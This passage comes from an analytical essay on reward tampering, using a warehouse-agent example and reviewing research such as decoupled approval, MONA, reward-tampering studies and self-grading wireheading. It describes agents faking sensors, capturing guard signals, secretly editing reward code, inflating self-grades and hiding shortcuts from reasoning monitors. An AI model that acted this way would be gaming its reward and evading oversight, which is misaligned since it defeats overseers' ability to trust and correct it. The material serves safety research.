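Weights should also change smoothly. Gibbons describes how division managers at H. J. Heinz, who received a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services they hadn't yet received. In the warehouse, suppose the agent has stored 9.9 parts and passes if the scale reads at least 10. Faking the last tenth of a part on the scale costs 0.25, while faking a whole part costs 25. Any agent that valued a pass at more than 0.25 would fake the last tenth if it had no easier way to pass.

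*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds the same pattern in a system that selects agents according to the probabilities they report. The paper calculates the best report for agents whose honest report falls just short of a cutoff. With the cutoff alone, all of them do best by exaggerating. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities reduces that share to 28%. The penalty can't eliminate exaggeration because it grows with the square of a small lie, while the benefit of being selected is fixed, so a small enough lie still benefits the agent. The paper's own mechanism adds audits and payments that offset the benefit of being selected, which brings the share to 0% if the system sets the payments correctly. These figures describe best responses in a model, and real agents may behave differently.

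### When the agent captures the guard

All of these designs use one signal to protect another, and the protecting signal may be open to tampering too. *Environmental goals*, an Arbital page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this problem with an AI that should put an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot. The AI could instead make an easily made fake apricot or take control of the button. Suppose the designers add a second channel, Q, which reports whether the AI has interfered with the reward channel, R. The objection is that as the AI's range of action grows, it will eventually be able to interfere with Q too, for instance by putting a television screen in front of any sensor.

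In the warehouse, the scale is a check on the camera, and g measures how much control the agent has over the scale. The scale can still help when the agent partly controls it. At g = 0.52, the agent can push on the scale about half as effectively as with sand, yet adding the scale raises the effort needed to fake the work from 0.25 with the camera alone to 1.0, the same as honest work. If g is 0.15 today, the agent would have to become about 3.5 times as good at reaching the scale before faking took no more effort than honest work.

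But the same arithmetic supports the objection in the long run. Suppose that every extra instrument needs its own tampering and adds 1 to the faking price K, so that nine of them bring K to 9. If the agent then becomes ten times as good at tampering while its honest skills stay the same, each instrument adds only 0.01, and the overseer needs 900 to keep K at 9. K grows in proportion to the number of instruments but falls with the square of the agent's skill at tampering, so an overseer can't rely on adding instruments indefinitely.

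The analysis also doesn't cover abilities that nobody has listed or tested. Arbital's page describes a toy problem in which the AI's actions stay within a narrow range during early training, and some ways of getting reward without apricots become available only once that range widens. If the seal under the scale holds against any effort up to 0.5 an hour and breaks above that, every test with smaller efforts would give g = 0, and testers would conclude that the agent can't fake the two instruments together. An agent that pushed harder could then have g = 1 and a faking price of 0.45. No calculation from the earlier data could have revealed this, because the data would be the same whether or not the seal could break.

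Arbital's page looks for a lasting solution in how people train the AI. Until people find one, an overseer can record the gain at which faking each signal becomes easier than honest work, and measure it again whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new model replaces it. The tests should allow the agent at least as much effort as it will be able to use in deployment.

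## Judging whether the agent has reason to steer, and removing it

Measuring how well an agent can reach a signal doesn't establish whether it has a reason to do so. The warehouse agent gains from putting up empty boxes if the owner scores it on the camera's count. If the owner never looks at the camera, the agent can still put up the boxes, but it gains nothing. Researchers have found ways to read an agent's incentives off a diagram and to train agents so that they have less to gain from tampering.

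### From the agent's choice to its reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work with causal influence diagrams. These are drawings of arrows, like the one used to find which signals the warehouse agent can reach, with two special kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and a utility node stands for something the agent tries to make as large as possible, such as its reward. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and every other arrow shows a causal influence. If the owner scores the warehouse agent on the camera's count, the important paths are:

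choice → parts → camera → reward

choice → boxes → camera → reward

The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is one of its means of getting reward. To test for this, take an optimal plan and imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other action d. Write U for the agent's total reward and U(X_d) for its reward in this imagined case. The incentive exists if, for every optimal plan, some d makes

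E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E is the average over everything uncertain, given what the agent knows. An agent that weighs the camera's count against the energy it spends gets 80% of the reading from empty boxes. If the number of boxes alone were what it would have been had the agent done nothing, the reading would fall by 80%, so the agent has a control incentive on the boxes. Changing the floor scale's reading in the same way would leave the reward as it was, because nothing leads from the scale to the reward.

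Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the strengths of the arrows. If there is a path, some set of strengths would produce the incentive, but the actual strengths may not. For example, if the owner scores the agent by the formula that recovers the stock from both instruments, the boxes have two paths to the reward, but their effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing through the boxes. The agent does gain by making the camera's count too low, because the formula subtracts a ninth of that count. Hiding one real part from the camera would raise the score by a ninth of a part.

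The definition leaves out side effects. If the owner pays based on a hand count but the robots leave empty packaging on the shelves as they work, the agent inflates the camera's reading without having an incentive to. Anyone else who relies on the camera would get the wrong number.

A related idea, value of control, applies to variables the agent would benefit from setting, even if it can't. An agent scored on the floor scale would benefit from an error in the scale, but it can't cause one because the floor is sealed. The overseer can keep a list of such variables, because a new tool that lets the agent change any of them immediately creates a control incentive.

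A designer can remove an incentive by changing what the agent's reward depends on. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, which influence clicks, so the system may gain by making those opinions more extreme and the clicks easier to predict. The paper proposes instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the posts had any effect.

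Everitt and colleagues point out that these diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is. In the warehouse, an agent scored on either the camera or the scale has a path through the boxes, but the price ratio shows that one path is far more tempting than the other.

### Keeping the scoring rule out of the agent's plans

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses these diagrams to compare ways of removing the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may get around most defences. They therefore look for designs that give even a very capable agent no reason to tamper.

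The running example is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the scoring rule initially rewards rocks. One floor tile sets the points for each rock, and another sets the points for each diamond. Stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects both values. An ordinary optimal agent sets both values to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

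In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy, which is to have the agent judge every future by its current scoring rule. The agent then gains nothing by changing the rule, because the old rule still scores the result. But it may foresee that a new rule would change its later actions, and that the old rule would score those actions badly. That gives it a reason to resist correction, and in the grid it avoids the user. An agent that plans as if its current rule will always guide it has no incentive to tamper with the rule or to resist correction, so it neither touches the tiles nor avoids the user. But it doesn't prepare for a new goal, and may put itself where it can't achieve one.

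These results assume that the scoring rule affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the rule, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the score depends only on the state of the world, not on the user's latest corrections.

Another remedy treats the user's corrections as evidence about the user's wishes, which the agent can't change. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as early as possible. Its remaining incentive is to get better evidence, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. The designers have to specify in advance how users' behaviour reflects their wishes, and the usual assumption that users act more or less rationally doesn't hold for data that the agent has corrupted. One variant avoids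 this problem by having the agent follow the rule that the user would have set if the agent had acted on some fixed, harmless policy.

None of this stops an agent from tampering with a sensor. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, and the current scoring rule rewards it for what the lens shows. If the reward can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and a fixed set of instructions could do the task reliably, then there is a rule that rewards only the right behavior. But writing a rule that rewards a single course of action would usually be harder than programming that course of action directly.

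Bill Hibbard, another computer scientist, suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. A warehouse agent that shelves an empty box knows that the box is empty, so a score based on how many parts it believes are in stock would not rise. This works only if the scoring program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is close to what Christiano and colleagues want from the predictor in the vault. The agent must also have accurate beliefs about the stock, but an agent that learns to predict its observations has no reason to form them if no observation it could make would reveal whether the boxes are empty.

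Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent has some reason to leave a sensor alone if it needs the sensor for its own work. An agent that navigates by camera would blind itself by covering the lens. Giving the overseer a separate camera removes that reason, so independent sensors can strengthen the incentive to tamper even when they make tampering harder.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

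Suppose the warehouse manager rates the agent's actions, and the ratings pass through a file the agent can edit. The manager gives storing parts a 1 and editing the file a 0, but an edit adds 5 to the next rating that arrives. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 after storing and 5 after editing, so it learns to edit.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change what the rating is about. Each round of training has four steps:

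1. The agent draws an action to carry out. From the same probabilities, it separately draws an action to ask about.
2. It carries out the first action, which may corrupt the ratings.
3. The manager rates the action the agent asked about, taking its long-term effects into account, and the agent receives the rating with any corruption included.
4. Training makes the action the agent asked about more or less likely, according to that rating. The action it carried out gets no credit.

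If the agent edits the file with probability q, the corruption adds 5q to the average rating of every action. A question about storing receives 1 + 5q on average, and a question about editing receives 5q. Storing's average is higher by 1 for any q, as in the manager's true ratings.

The proof for the version based on policy gradients (a standard training method) is short. Let k be the action that the agent asks about, δ(k) the true rating and c the corruption. Training changes the model's parameters in proportion to

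(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)

where π(k) is the probability of k and ∇ log π(k) is the direction that raises it. Because the agent draws k independently of the action that caused c, the average of the part with c is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). That last average is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from clean ratings, although the corruption makes individual updates noisier.

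This requires the corruption to add the same amount regardless of what the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If an edit replaced every rating with a 5, the agent would have nothing to learn from. An edit might also raise only the ratings of edits. In the example, questions about storing would then receive 1 and questions about editing 5q, so training would favour editing once q exceeded 0.2. An agent that seldom edits would still learn not to, but one that already edits often would learn to edit more. Uesato and colleagues suspect their guarantee could extend to such cases if actions that raise their own ratings are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

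#### The REALab experiments

The method was tested in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback passes through physical objects. Each number in the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, so an agent can change its own feedback by pushing or carrying a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking it ends the episode. An episode was counted as involving tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

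| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
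| Ordinary learning, true rewards out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from a simpler change that all four approval methods share. They train the agent to seek approval only for its next action, ignoring later rewards. Without decoupling, such an agent still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't go looking for them. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients.

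Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples, and it caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards, and it was much more reliable than a human rater would be. Human raters would have to judge actions whose results they never see. Training also took about 100 million steps for most of the methods, too many for people to rate.

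### Removing the reward for long plans

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on multi-step reward hacking, which is tampering that takes at least two steps to earn the high reward. In the warehouse, for example, filling boxes with sand gains nothing in the hour the agent does it, but it lets the agent fool both the camera and the scale an hour later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the filling because it credits each action with the rewards that follow.

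MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer can use a model, a panel of people or a long investigation to make the estimate, but must not use what actually happened after the action. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, as long as the overseer sees the point of the preparation. It would fill boxes with sand only if the overseer thought this was a good idea.

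Farquhar and colleagues use the control incentives from *Agent Incentives* to prove their main theoretical claim. An ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive on the present state and reward and on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the present state, the present reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a fake that would increase its later reward, even if it knows how to.

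In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, but nothing checked whether they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. It earned a high reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did much better on those tests. In another experiment, on a simple grid with a camera, the agent was meant to score with one block but could score twice if it first obstructed the camera. It learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

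The method reduces the agent's performance. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of such a move would not approve it, so a MONA agent would have no reason to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this tradeoff for future, strongly superhuman systems, but in 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, whose risks they considered limited.

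MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that raises the reward immediately. If the warehouse agent's immediate reward is the camera's count, shelving an empty box still raises that reward within the hour. The agent also has an incentive to win approval by misleading the person who gives it. If the overseer bases approval on observed results, the agent can again gain from long plans, as one of the experiments confirmed. MONA does nothing about plans that fit inside one step, which could be a single instruction such as "organise the stockroom" that covers a whole day of filling and shelving boxes. Uesato and colleagues give this limitation as the reason for adding decoupling when an agent chooses among such broad actions.

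### What models have done with signals in reach

Incentive diagrams describe agents that choose the best plan for a known objective. Real models may fail to find that plan, or may carry over habits from other training. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) is an early demonstration of such a carry-over. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with agreeing with a user's political views and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that set its reward, without having trained it to change such code. The model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

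Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it. Standard training for harmlessness made no significant difference. The setting was artificial, since the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. But the result shows that removing an incentive from one training task may not be enough, because the model may have learned tampering elsewhere.

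The incentive was much more direct in a November 2025 experiment reported in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026). Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. A control group received the outside reward and gave no grades.

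A model can give itself a 1 as easily as any other grade. When Llama's grades of its own summaries set its reward, its average reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality was about 0.05. The control model's quality was about 0.20. Grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the excess was ordinary overconfidence and the incentive added about 0.37. Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model that fakes a signal doesn't necessarily stop doing the work.

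Africa and Ting conclude that, at this scale, separating grades from reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grades. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate them if it understood that people use them to decide whether to deploy it. The diagram would then need an arrow from the grades to the deployment decision, which the designer's account of the reward would not include.

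An overseer can also create the incentive by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

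If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the ones the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. The model need not have planned to deceive anyone. It could lower a penalty on its writing by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and mentioning fewer seems to have been easier to learn. Scoring written reasoning makes it less useful as an oversight signal, because its usefulness depends partly on training not rewarding the model for changing it.

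Developers may also discover late that a model can control this signal. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its written reasoning than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. The ability isn't evidence that a model has a motive to use it, but a developer who doesn't know about the ability has no reason to check what the training rewards.

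### When a helpful assistant would interfere

In all the cases so far, the agent's reward differs from what its overseer wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants would sometimes interfere with what the human sees.

In this model, a human and an assistant share one reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, and each may see only part of the world. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second from the first, perhaps by adding randomness, without knowing anything else about the world. An assistant's action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal.

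An assistant that shares the human's goal will often be open with them. For example, suppose an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. If the human then runs an experiment, the reward is 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment yields -0.5 on average, so the human shouldn't run it. The best assistant therefore turns the logs on, which reveals its own failures but raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5, because the human can run the experiment only when the installation worked. More generally, if the assistant sees nothing that the human can't see, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference.

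The result changes when the assistant knows something it can't tell the human. Suppose a human asks for a list of ten versions of a program. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system, and it can only remove entries from the list. Its best option is to hide the incompatible versions, so that the human picks one that works. This works even if the human doesn't know about the filtering.

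If the human does know about it, the shorter list is more informative because it shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares the assistant's whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference in this sense. They use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant withholds information.

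An assistant might also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, a human has to choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to have a graphics processor, watches which one the human picks, and uses that choice to guide later decisions. This helps in the long run, but it relies on showing the human something false, and it is unnecessary if the human can state a preference.

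The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues suppose that the human is more likely to choose wrongly when the options are close in value. In their example, two settings of a command differ by either 1 or 7 units, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact difference. A short summary only identifies the better setting, so the human expects a difference of 4. At the error rate in their example, the human gains 3.93 units on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because the human makes more mistakes after learning that the difference is only 1.

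They also simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a human. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers, one that the human could see and one that only the assistant might see. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself. With a more careful human, hiding a few products passed on what the assistant knew, but hiding too many wasted what the human knew. Hiding products only did harm when the assistant had no private information, and the more it knew, the more it was worth hiding. They ran 30,000 trials per setting, with a formula in place of human subjects.

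An overseer who treats all steering as misconduct would therefore punish some helpful behaviour. Suppose the warehouse agent finds ten cracked parts and covers them so that the manager won't ship them. The camera's count falls by ten while the stock stays the same. This is tampering under the definition used here, even though the manager may be better off. But the proofs assume that the assistant shares the human's goals, and an overseer is trying to find out whether it does.

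The results about communication are more useful to an overseer, because they show that a well-meaning agent has little reason to interfere with observations when it can communicate. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can exchange messages freely, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference, even when the human takes every observation at face value. If the agent can report the cracked parts, it has no need to cover them. An overseer can provide a channel for such reports and then treat unreported interference as evidence against the agent.

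This rule is weaker when messages take time to read or are easy to misunderstand, and it doesn't cover cases where a human chooses better with less information. People will want agents to summarise long logs, and every summary leaves something out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For a log, this means storing the original where the agent can't edit it and having somebody check a random sample of summaries against the original.
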